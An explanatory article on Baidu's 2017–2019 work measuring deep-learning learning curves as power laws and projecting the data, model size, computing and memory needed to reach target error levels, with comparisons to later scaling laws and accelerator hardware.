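# Baidu's projections of the data, computing power and memory needed for more accurate deep learning (2018–2019)

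## What Baidu's researchers had measured by 2017, and what they asked next

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to recognize pictures, transcribe speech or predict text. In 2017 researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet search company, measured how the error of such networks falls as the training data grows, and found the relation regular enough to extrapolate. Over the next two years, members of the same group used it to estimate the data, computation and memory needed to reach target error levels well below those of the best existing systems.

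The work came out of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale, California, one of three labs in the company's research arm under the computer scientist Andrew Ng (Baidu, 2014). Joel Hestness had a doctorate in computer architecture from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Newsha Ardalani had written a thesis there on forecasting processor speed, *Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2016). Gregory Diamos led the lab's computer systems research and had earlier worked on NVIDIA's Volta processor, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Greg Diamos* (2018).

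Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos all had hardware backgrounds. In their main paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), they asked what hardware designers must build if accuracy improves predictably with scale. Chip designers have to guess what software will run on their chips, and researchers keep changing the structure of their networks in ways nobody can forecast. Growth in data and model size is easier to forecast, provided accuracy follows from it by a known rule.

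### Training and the machines that do it

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, and the model's size is the number of parameters. Training sets their values. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces it. Each round, called a training step, uses a batch of examples, often a few dozen or a few hundred. An epoch is one pass through the whole training dataset.

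Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images at the time, slide small filters across a picture and so reuse the same parameters at every position. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and reuses the same parameters at each step. Baidu's researchers mainly used a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory). They used LSTMs and a related kind, the recurrent highway network, as language models, which predict the next word or character of a text.

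A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers such as those in a neural network, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a processor performs per second. Accelerators are processors built for fast parallel arithmetic; the best known is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An accelerator's memory capacity, typically 16 or 32 gigabytes in 2019, limits the size of the model and batch it can hold. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between that memory and the arithmetic units. When bandwidth is too low for the task, the arithmetic units sit idle.

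### How the 2017 study worked

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang, Diamos, Ardalani and five colleagues studied machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field, they took a leading network design and a large dataset, shuffled the data, and drew subsets that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the whole, then 0.2%, then 0.4%, and so on), spanning two to three orders of magnitude. At each size, they searched for the version of the network with the lowest error on a separate set of examples not used in training. They varied the number of layers or their width, and in most cases also the batch size and the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the network). The work used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

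The best model size has to be found for each amount of data because a network of fixed size stops improving once there is too much data for its size. In the speech tests, a model with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. With the best-sized model at each amount of data, error keeps falling for much longer. From here on, "learning curve" means the relation between the amount of training data and a model's error on new data, using the best-sized model for each amount.

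In every field the curve had a long stretch that fitted a power law,

error ≈ α·m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α sets the height of the curve, and β is a negative exponent. In a power law, multiplying m by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the curve becomes a straight line, and β is its slope.

Small differences in β have large effects. The exponent for word language models is −0.066, so doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.066, or about 0.955, which is a cut of about 4.5%. The exponent for image classification is −0.309, so the same doubling cuts the error by about 19%. The exponents in the table come from Hestness and colleagues, and the effects are calculated from the formula.

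| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Cut in error from doubling the data | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language models (LSTM) | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.5% | about 36,000× |
| Character language models | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 6.3% | about 1,600× |
| Machine translation | Share of wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 8.5% | about 225× |
| Speech recognition (Deep Speech 2) | Character error rate | −0.299 | 19% | about 10× |
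| Image classification | Share of wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19% | about 9× |

The last column assumes that the power law holds that far, and it may well not for text. The measures also differ, so a 4.5% reduction in cross-entropy is not the same gain as a 4.5% reduction in the rate of wrong guesses. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word or character that came next.

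### Slower than theory, with a slope that would not move

Most theoretical work had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. A coin shows where the first figure comes from. Someone who estimates a coin's bias by counting heads will be off by an amount that shrinks, on average, with the square root of the number of tosses, so four times the tosses halve the error. Hestness and colleagues include a proof of this in an appendix. Their measured exponents for real tasks mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, and they had no explanation for the gap. (One result fell outside the range. When they counted an image as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses, the exponent was −0.488. They caution that this score is not a true distance between prediction and answer.)

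Theorists have since proposed explanations for the shape of these learning curves. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives it mainly from how often different situations occur. If all are equally frequent, error falls exponentially. If a few are common and a great many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law, the learning curve is also a power law. Its exponent has the size a/(a+1), where a is the exponent of the frequency distribution. This would fit language, where rare words and constructions are plentiful. But according to the same paper, three distinct mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape, so a good fit to Baidu's data does not show which mechanism was responsible.

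Better designs lowered the curves without steepening them, so each further percentage reduction in error still took the same proportional increase in data. Recurrent highway networks process a sequence quite differently from LSTMs, yet the two gave nearly parallel lines on word prediction. LSTMs with four layers were about 1.5% less accurate than those with two, but improved by the same proportion with extra data. Two speech recognizers with different internal structures had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Changing the rule for adjusting the parameters lowered the character-model curve by about 5% but barely changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent."

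That is a report of a few failed attempts. The researchers tested two kinds of network each for word prediction and speech recognition, one kind for each of the other tasks, and no transformers, which soon replaced recurrent networks in language work. Whether a change of architecture can change the exponent is still an open question in 2026. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that the details of architecture and data affect only the coefficients (the counterpart of α). But Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, changed the exponents of transformers, most of all with designs based on model growth. One such model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a standard benchmark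 with roughly one-twentieth of the computing, and the advantage grew with scale.

Neither paper quite tests the 2017 claim, because Baidu varied the amount of data, while Chen and colleagues vary the amount of computing, and Liu and Gore write about training time, model size and computing. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a survey, cites a closer test by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who studied networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building the symmetries of the physical problem into the network changed the exponents for data, model size and computing. So the fixed slope seems to describe the networks Baidu tried rather than deep learning in general.

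The appendix to the 2017 study lists learning-curve slopes of −0.066 for LSTMs and −0.070 for recurrent highway networks on the same word-prediction task. The team reasonably treated these as the same slope, but the difference matters for projections, because cutting the error by a quarter takes about 78 times the data at −0.066 and about 61 times at −0.070. A new architecture with a steeper curve would reduce the data needed far more.

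### Model size, and the two ends of the curve

Models had to grow with the data, but more slowly. Hestness and colleagues fitted a second power law to the size of the best model at each amount of data, and the exponent was below 1 wherever they measured it: about 0.57 for image classification, 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs on words, and between 0.78 and 0.92 for character models. At 0.69, doubling the data requires about 61% more parameters. An exponent below 1 is desirable because, according to the 2019 paper, a model that had to grow as fast as its dataset would have no advantage over simply storing the dataset.

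The straight line does not run forever in either direction, and the study divides the curve into three regions:

- In the small data region the model has seen too little to do better than guessing. Image classifiers stayed there until they had about 25 pictures of each kind of object.
- The power-law region follows, where each new example helps by a predictable amount.
- In the irreducible region the curve flattens toward a floor that more data cannot lower, because the examples contain wrong labels or because the answer is partly a matter of chance. (No model can always guess the next word of a sentence.)

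The team reached the error floor only on toy problems. For the real tasks, they knew that a floor probably existed but not where it was, so any projection had to assume that the power law would hold down to the chosen error level. The largest models on the largest subsets also tended to do worse than the power law predicted. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training big models. In the word models, further tuning brought the error back to the predicted level or just above it, which supports their explanation but also means that staying close to the power law took extra tuning.

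A later biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, credits Diamos with having "discovered Scaling Laws" two years before OpenAI. The 2017 paper claims less and cites earlier work with similar results. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill had trained word-choice models on growing parts of a billion-word corpus, with results that look like a power law, and an earlier Baidu speech system had shown the same pattern. Baidu's researchers claimed that the breadth of their study was new, since it covered several fields and architectures and measured model size alongside error.

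### From learning curves to hardware

Hardware had already limited the 2017 study, most often because the GPUs ran out of memory when the team tried to train the largest models on the largest datasets. The longest runs took six weeks. Hestness and colleagues also saw that they could use the curves to calculate what a chosen error level would require. The first power law gives the amount of data needed, the second gives the model size for that data, and together these determine the computing needed for training. Each new generation of faster chips would then bring a predictable improvement in accuracy, larger for some tasks than for others.

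The 2019 paper carried out that calculation for five tasks, with words and characters as separate language-modeling problems. Several related pieces of work appeared around it:

- **February 2018.** Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, a short paper for the SysML conference at Stanford, asked whether larger models must take longer to train.
- **October 2018.** Patwary, Chabbi and colleagues (2018), in *Language Modeling at Scale*, asked how to train language models on more text and more GPUs when memory within each GPU and communication between them stand in the way. Diamos was a co-author.
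- **February 2019.** Hestness and colleagues presented *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming, in Washington, DC, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv that September. It asked what data, model sizes and hardware the five tasks would need to reach their target accuracies.
- **With the 2019 paper.** The authors released Catamount, an open-source tool for working out how much arithmetic, memory traffic and memory a given network needs as it grows, without having to train it.

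## How much data and how large a model five tasks would need

To turn learning curves into a forecast, Hestness and colleagues ran them backward. For each task they chose a target accuracy, meaning the error level they wanted a model to reach, and solved the power law for the amount of data that would produce it. The height of the curve, α, cancels out. The growth in data then depends only on the size of the improvement and the exponent:

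data growth = (current error ÷ target error)^(1/|β|)

For the size of the best model the formula is

p(m) ≈ σ·m^β_p

Here σ is a constant for the task and β_p is an exponent between 0.5 and 1. If the data grows by some factor, the model therefore grows by that factor raised to the power β_p. The constants come from the 2017 measurements, with small differences.

| Task | Current error | Target | β | β_p | Data growth | Parameter growth | Projected data | Projected parameters |
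|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language model | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | −0.066 | 0.68 | 100× | 23× | 77 billion words | 23.8 billion |
| Character language model | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | −0.092 | 0.89 | 971× | 456× | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | −0.128 | 0.68 | 750× | 90× | 97.4 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion |
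| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | −0.291 | 0.54 | 33× | 6.6× | 14 billion characters | 727 million |
| Image classification | 19.4% top-1 error | 5% | −0.309 | 0.57 | 81× | 12× | 103 million images | 732 million |

Nats and bits are units of cross-entropy, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong.

The exponent affects how much data a task needs more than the size of the improvement does. Translation needs 750 times the data for a 2.3-fold cut in error, while the image task needs 81 times for a 3.9-fold cut. The order changes again when the data is measured in bytes. The speech recordings already filled 1,674 gigabytes, so 33 times as much is about 55 terabytes, while 971 times the character text is less than 4 terabytes. Companies were already moving toward datasets and models of such sizes. According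 to Hestness and colleagues, Google had trained image classifiers on 300 times more pictures than earlier datasets held, and wanted to train a trillion-parameter language model on a trillion words.

### The word model, step by step

The best LSTM had a cross-entropy of 3.37 nats per word, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 29 equally likely words. At the target of 2.48 nats the choice would be among about 12. The calculation goes as follows:

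1. The required improvement is 3.37 ÷ 2.48, or 1.359.
2. The exponent of −0.066 turns into a power of 1 ÷ 0.066, or 15.15.
3. The data must grow by 1.359^15.15, which is about 104. The paper gives 100.
4. The existing dataset had 768 million words, so the new one needs about 77 billion.
5. The model grows by 100^0.68, or about 23. The formula for p(m) gives about 1.04 billion parameters for the existing dataset and 23.8 billion for the new one.

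With a power of 15, the data requirement is very sensitive to the target. Setting the target 1% lower raises the requirement by 16%, compared with about 3% for images, where the power is about 3.2.

### Recomputing the other tasks

The growth factors marked "recomputed" in the next table come from putting the paper's published errors and exponents into the two formulas. They do not appear in the paper.

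| Task | Data growth, published | Data growth, recomputed | Parameter growth, published | Parameter growth, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language model | 100× | 104× | 23× | 24× |
| Character language model | 971× | 836× | 456× | 399× |
| Translation | 750× | 750× | 90× | 90× |
| Speech recognition | 33× | 19.5× | 6.6× | 5.0× |
| Image classification | 81× | 80× | 12× | 12× |

Three rows agree apart from rounding, but the speech row does not, and nothing in the paper explains the difference. The published exponent gives 33× only if the target is about 3.4% instead of 4%. The published 33× leads to a dataset of 14 billion characters and a model of 727 million parameters, whereas 19.5× would give about 8.3 billion characters and 545 million parameters. The discrepancy therefore also affects the later estimates of computing.

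The character row has a likelier explanation. An exponent of −0.090 gives 971× exactly, and with the published α it also reproduces the current error of 1.30 bits, whereas −0.092 gives 1.24. The team probably calculated with −0.090 and printed −0.092. (The printed σ for this task also looks wrong. It gives a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters, some twelve times the 146 billion in the paper. The growth factor does not depend on σ.)

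A difference of 0.002 in the exponent is well within the uncertainty of the measurements. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found exponents of −0.0936 for character models trained with one optimizer and −0.0954 with another. Those values imply a need for 745 and 658 times as much data, respectively. Four defensible exponents for the same task therefore give estimates from 2.3 to 3.4 trillion characters of text, all assuming that the power law continues that far.

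### Text targets close to the floor

Baidu's researchers collected opinions from deep learning experts and looked up studies of the lowest error that any model could reach. For text, they relied on a 1951 study by the mathematician Claude Shannon. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* estimated how predictable English is by having a person guess passages letter by letter. With about 100 letters of context, the subject named the next letter on the first try 80 times in 100. From the full record of guesses, Shannon calculated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty.

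Baidu's character and word targets are both near the bottom of that range. The character target is 0.70 bits per character. The word target is 2.48 nats per word, which is about 0.65 bits per character, using Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per English word and adding one for the space.

Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, and later work mostly lowered the upper end. Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) cites a 1978 gambling experiment by Cover and King that put the upper bound at 1.25 bits. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney argued for 1.1 bits or less. The true value could still be above 0.70, in which case no amount of data would reach the target. Shannon's subject also had an easier task than Baidu's character models, with 27 symbols to predict (the letters and the space) instead of 98, which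 included digits and punctuation.

Hestness and colleagues set the text targets near the floor, where the error curve should flatten, but the formula behind their projection has no floor and so leaves out that flattening.

If the floor for characters is 0.6 bits, only 0.70 of the current 1.30 bits can be removed, and reaching the target means cutting that part sevenfold, to 0.10. Assuming the curve has its published slope at the current dataset size, this would take roughly 88,000 times the data, not 971 times. The 0.6-bit floor is an assumption, as is the floor of zero behind the 971× figure.

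Later scaling laws put the floor into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the cross-entropy of a language model as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, and E is the uncertainty of the text itself. In this formula α and β are positive exponents for model size and data, and A and B are constants. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, keep a constant limit of this kind in a much more general formula, which also covers training steps and settings such as the learning rate. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with the simpler form.

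### Dividing growth between data and parameters

Under Baidu's rule data grows faster than parameters. In the word model, doubling the number of parameters goes with about 2.8 times the data.

A year later, OpenAI researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that data could grow more slowly than the model. A model eight times larger needed only about five times the data to avoid overfitting, which is fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. For a fixed amount of computing, data should grow even more slowly relative to the model, and most of any increase in computing should go into a larger model. In their related-work section, the researchers call the two Baidu papers "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature" and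 note that Baidu found super-linear growth of data with model size while they found sub-linear growth, but they do not explain the difference.

Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that store a vector for each vocabulary item, and found cleaner trends that way. Baidu's 2019 formula for the word model includes them. These parameters make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so including them makes model size appear to grow more slowly. The networks and the precautions against overfitting also differed.

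Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 transformers and concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally. They traced the earlier result partly to the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of the models in the earlier study were also much smaller. As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks.

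The next table compares the rules for ten times as much computing. The Baidu rows are a conversion, not published figures, and assume that computing grows with parameters times data and that the number of passes through the data stays the same.

| Rule | Growth in parameters | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word model | 2.5× | 3.9× |
| Hestness and colleagues, character model | 3.0× | 3.4× |
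| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5× | 1.8× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fit of the formula with a floor | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, two other methods | 3.1–3.2× | 3.2× |

In this comparison, Baidu's exponents are closer to Chinchilla's than Kaplan's are, and the character model's exponent almost matches one of the Chinchilla fits. The agreement is partly luck. Baidu looked for the model that gets the lowest error from a fixed dataset, with as much training as it needs, while Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest error from a fixed amount of computing, without reusing text.

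Baidu's projection for word language models has about 3 words, or between 4 and 5 tokens, per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* later led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses as its dividing line. By that rule, Baidu's projected dataset would suit a model of about 5 billion parameters rather than the projected 23.8 billion.

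The best ratio is not always 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which higher-quality data lowered it. Developers also deliberately exceed 20, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, because a small model trained on extra text costs less to run. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against treating any such exponent as universal, since the estimates depend on the model and the method.

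The same caution applies to Baidu's data exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.095 for transformers limited by data, compared with 0.066 for Baidu's word-level LSTMs. The two studies used different texts and units, but putting 0.095 into Baidu's word calculation reduces the projected growth in data from 104 times to about 25 times.

### Have models reached the targets?

Hestness and colleagues set the image target at 5% top-1 error, but the source they cite doesn't support that figure. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the report on the field's main competition, gives a human error rate of 5.1%. That is a top-5 rate, which allows five guesses per picture. It also comes from one person, who practiced on 500 pictures and then labeled 1,500. A second person, with less practice, had an error rate of 12.0%. The report gives no human error rate for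 a single guess, which is a much harder test because many of the pictures show several objects and the person has to pick the one the label names.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published machine result below 5.1% on the original measure, top-5 error, four years before the Baidu paper. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning top-5 errors of 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired the classification contest. Competitors used the same set of about 1.2 million training pictures throughout, so better network designs lowered the error without more data. Those scores do not show whether the networks met the 5% top-1 target, because a network can include the right label among its five guesses without ranking it first.

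The 4% target for speech is a character error rate, but its cited source, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), reports word errors. That system got 5.1% of words wrong on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. Professional transcribers had got 5.9% wrong in Microsoft's own test and 5.1% in a more careful one by IBM. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) calls the human rate a moving target for this reason. A wrong word usually has some correct letters, so a word error rate of 5.1% may well correspond to a character error rate below 4%. If so, Microsoft's system had met the target before Baidu set it, though on different recordings and with help from language models, which Baidu left out of its speech tests.

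Baidu cited no study for its 12% translation target, so the figure presumably came from the experts. It is also the hardest target to check. Baidu counted how often a model failed to predict the next word piece of one reference translation, but a good translation can use different words. Translation researchers usually score whole sentences, and those scores do not convert into word-piece error rates.

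For text, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues allows an estimate. It predicts cross-entropy from parameters and data together:

L = [(N_c/N)^0.8 + D_c/D]^0.095

with N_c = 8.8 × 10^13 and D_c = 5.4 × 10^13. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Those numbers give 1.73 nats per token. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averages about 1.4 tokens and a token about 4.2 characters, so the prediction is about 2.45 nats per word, or 0.60 bits per character. Both are below Baidu's targets. The calculation extends the formula to a model more than a hundred times larger than any used to fit it, so the narrow margin on the word target means little, but transformers had probably come close to both targets on web text by 2020.

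Baidu, however, tested its models on the Billion Word dataset instead of web text. The dataset consists of shuffled single sentences, so a model cannot use earlier sentences as context, and transformers lose much of their advantage over LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted as well as transformers near the start of a passage and fell behind only later in it. The dataset has also been public since 2013, so a model trained on large parts of the web may have been trained on the test sentences.

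GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, close to the 146 billion projected for the character language model. Its training text was about 1.3 trillion characters, a little over a third of the projected 3.4 trillion.

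## Computing, memory and time on a single accelerator

Hestness and colleagues measured smaller versions of the same networks, worked out how the requirements of a training step grow with model size, and extended the trend to the projected sizes. They did not train the projected models. They calculated that a single epoch on one accelerator would take about three months for images and speech, and 9,600 years for character language models.

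### Counting operations

The team trained each network on NVIDIA GPUs with TensorFlow, Google's deep learning software, and recorded 100 to 500 randomly chosen training steps with a modified profiling tool. They averaged the measurements because sentences and recordings vary in length, and a recurrent network does more computation on longer ones. They enlarged the image networks by adding layers and filters. They widened the layers of most recurrent networks instead, because adding layers no longer made those networks more accurate.

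Baidu's researchers counted only the arithmetic that the network's mathematics requires. A processor also executes instructions that compute memory addresses and control loops, and its speed depends on its caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and on how well programmers have tuned the code. Nobody can model all of that for every present and future chip, but a matrix product needs the same multiplications and additions on any of them.

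The team likewise calculated memory traffic as the number of bytes that each operation must read as input and write as output, ignoring caches. To estimate the memory footprint, they followed the operations in order, freed each intermediate result after its last use, and recorded the peak memory use. These estimates agreed with TensorFlow's figures until a model filled about 80% of a 12-gigabyte GPU. TensorFlow then began moving data to the host computer's memory and left that data out of its figures.

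Catamount, the tool released with the paper, automates this analysis. It reads a saved description of a network, replaces the dimensions with symbols, and prints formulas for arithmetic, memory traffic and memory footprint. It needs no GPU, and an ordinary computer can regenerate the paper's measurements in under two hours.

### The cost formulas

For a model with p parameters, three approximations describe a training step:

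- arithmetic per example ≈ γp
- memory traffic ≈ λp + μb√p
- memory footprint ≈ δp

Here b is the subbatch, the number of examples that one accelerator processes in a step, and the Greek letters are constants for each kind of network.

The first formula follows from the structure of an LSTM. Suppose it has l layers of width h and a vocabulary of v words. Each layer has four internal components, and each component has h² parameters for the current input and another h² for the output of the previous time step, so l layers have 8h²l. The table that stores a vector for each word adds hv, and so does the output layer that scores each possible next word:

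p ≈ 8h²l + 2hv

Using a parameter in a matrix product takes one multiplication and one addition. Over a sequence of q words, the recurrent layers therefore need 16h²lq FLOPs and the output layer needs 2hvq. Looking up a word's vector needs none. As h grows, the h² terms dominate, and the ratio of FLOPs to parameters approaches 2q. Working backward through the network to find the adjustments takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, which raises the ratio to 6q.

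The formulas that Catamount prints match this derivation. In an example from Baidu Research's *Catamount* documentation, the leading terms for each LSTM layer are 16h² FLOPs per example and time step in the forward pass and 32h² in the backward pass.

In the traffic formula, λp covers reading and updating the parameters, which does not depend on the subbatch. The other term covers intermediate results, which grow with the subbatch and with the width of the layers, roughly √p. Hestness and colleagues fitted these constants:

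| Task | γ, FLOPs per parameter | λ, bytes per parameter | μ | δ, bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language model | 481 | 1,755 | 30,784 | 11.9 |
| Character language model | 900 | 3,510 | 102,980 | 12.5 |
| Translation | 149 | 533 | 22,653 | 10.3 |
| Speech recognition | 775 | 3,100 | 162,750 | 32.9 |
| Image classification | 1,111 | 67 | 268,862 | 42.6 |

λ is higher for recurrent networks than for convolutional ones because a recurrent network accesses its parameters again at every time step. At 6q FLOPs per parameter for a sequence of length q, the word model's 481 FLOPs correspond to sequences of about 80 words. Its 1,755 bytes per parameter are therefore about 22 bytes per time step, or between five and six accesses to a 4-byte number. A convolutional network applies each filter to the whole image in one operation and needs 67 bytes per parameter for the whole training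 step.

### From operations to days

Operational intensity is the number of FLOPs performed per byte moved to or from memory. According to the formulas it is

γb ÷ (λ + μb/√p)

With a fixed subbatch, operational intensity rises as the model grows but cannot exceed γb/λ, which is about 35 FLOPs per byte for the word model with a subbatch of 128 examples.

The assumed accelerator resembled NVIDIA's V100, with 15.67 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second) on 32-bit numbers, 898 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 32 gigabytes of memory and a 6-megabyte cache. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 17.4 FLOPs per byte. Below that intensity, the arithmetic units wait for data. Hestness and colleagues assumed that software could reach 80% of the peak arithmetic rate and 70% of the peak bandwidth, which moves the threshold to 19.9. The roofline estimate of a step's duration is then the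 larger of two times:

time = max(FLOPs ÷ 80% of peak rate, bytes ÷ 70% of peak bandwidth)

For the word model, the arithmetic in a step takes 115 seconds and the memory traffic takes 66 seconds. The step time is the longer of the two. The estimate assumes that the model fits in memory, although none of the five models would fit comfortably.

A very large subbatch raises operational intensity but often takes 5 to 20 times the memory of a small one. The word model lost 40% of its throughput at the subbatch where the whole network just reached the threshold, because many individual operations were still waiting for data. The team chose the smallest subbatch that gave nearly the best time per example.

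| Task | Subbatch | Trillion FLOPs per step | Memory traffic per step | Footprint | Time per step | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language model | 128 | 1,444 | 41.5 TB | 272 GB | 115 s | 84 years |
| Character language model | 96 | 12,618 | 488.1 TB | 1,703 GB | 1,007 s | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 96 | 499 | 18.4 TB | 185 GB | 39.8 s | about 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 128 | 72 | 2.8 TB | 30 GB | 5.8 s | 93 days |
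| Image classification | 32 | 28 | 0.4 TB | 34 GB | 2.3 s | 84 days |

The speech and image models are almost the same size, at about 730 million parameters, but a training step for the speech model moves seven times as much data. The speech model performs about 26 FLOPs per byte, compared with about 70 for the image model. The image model also needs a subbatch only a quarter the size, which makes it easier to divide a large batch among many accelerators. With about 100 accelerators, an epoch for either task would take less than a day.

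Two of the language figures may be too high. The reported figure for translation is 499 trillion FLOPs per step, but the published constants give 270 trillion, and the paper does not explain the gap. The word model's 84-year epoch may also be about three times too long. It implies some 23 million steps with about 25 words per example, but the FLOPs counted for each example are enough for 80 words. Perhaps the team counted sentences, which average about 25 words in this dataset, and padded each to 80. With full 80-word examples, the epoch would take about 27 years.

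### A more realistic word model

Hestness and colleagues refined the word model before planning how to spread it over many machines. Scoring every word in a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so they added a projection, a smaller layer that narrows the LSTM's output before scoring. They also enlarged the vocabulary to match earlier work. The roofline time per step fell from 115 seconds to 9.89, the memory footprint to 113.8 gigabytes, and the time for one epoch to 2,707 days. They reported no learning curve for the altered network, so it is an assumption that the network would reach the same accuracy.

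The basic count of memory traffic assumes that a matrix product reads each input once. Real programs divide large matrices into tiles that fit in the cache, and with only 6 megabytes of cache they have to fetch the same numbers from main memory repeatedly. Counting these repeated reads raised the estimated time for one epoch to 4,671 days and cut utilization from 80% to 46%. On hardware the team could test, it also reduced the largest prediction error from 42% to 15%, though the model was still optimistic.

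The paper's table gives 4,071 days, but its text gives 4,671. The figure in the text must be right, because 80% × 2,707 ÷ 4,671 is 46%, while 4,071 would give 53%. The later plan for 2,048 accelerators also starts from 4,671 days.

### More memory, larger caches

Based on these results, Hestness and colleagues recommended accelerators with much more memory and larger on-chip caches. The language models needed 8 to 100 times the memory of existing accelerators, and larger caches would reduce the repeated reads. The researchers expected little of this to happen. Convolutional networks ran well in 16 or 32 gigabytes, so designers had no need to add more for them, and chip area used for cache or memory channels was unavailable for arithmetic units. New designs were heading toward more arithmetic per byte.

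NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, had shown Baidu's learning curves in a talk a year earlier. In his slides, *Scaling of Machine Learning* (Dally, 2018), he made a good argument for keeping data on the chip. In an older manufacturing process, fetching a 32-bit number from off-chip memory took 640 picojoules, while multiplying it took 3.7. But his main remedies were to use fewer bits per number and fewer parameters. The V100 already had tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers at 120 TFLOP/s, eight times its 32-bit rate.

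Baidu's estimates did not include the tensor cores, which a recurrent network could not have fully used. Using them with 16-bit numbers would cut the arithmetic in the original word model's step from 115 seconds to 15, but moving the data would still take 33 seconds, so the whole step would run only 3.5 times faster.

Transformers removed much of this obstacle. In training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, so it can combine them in one matrix product. For a layer 10,000 wide and 128 examples of 80 words each, an LSTM multiplies 128 rows of numbers by the parameters at each time step, which gives about 62 FLOPs per byte at 32 bits. A transformer can multiply all 10,240 rows together, which gives about 1,700 FLOPs per byte. Both do about the same arithmetic per parameter and word, apart from the transformer's attention calculation, which relates words to one another.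 Baidu Research later added BERT, an early transformer, to Catamount.

Memory per accelerator grew anyway. The ratios below come from dividing peak arithmetic rate by bandwidth.

| Accelerator | Number format | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak rate | FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's assumed chip | 32-bit | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 15.67 TFLOP/s | 17 |
| V100 with tensor cores | 16-bit | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 120 TFLOP/s | 133 |
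| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | about 300 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 16-bit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | about 310 |

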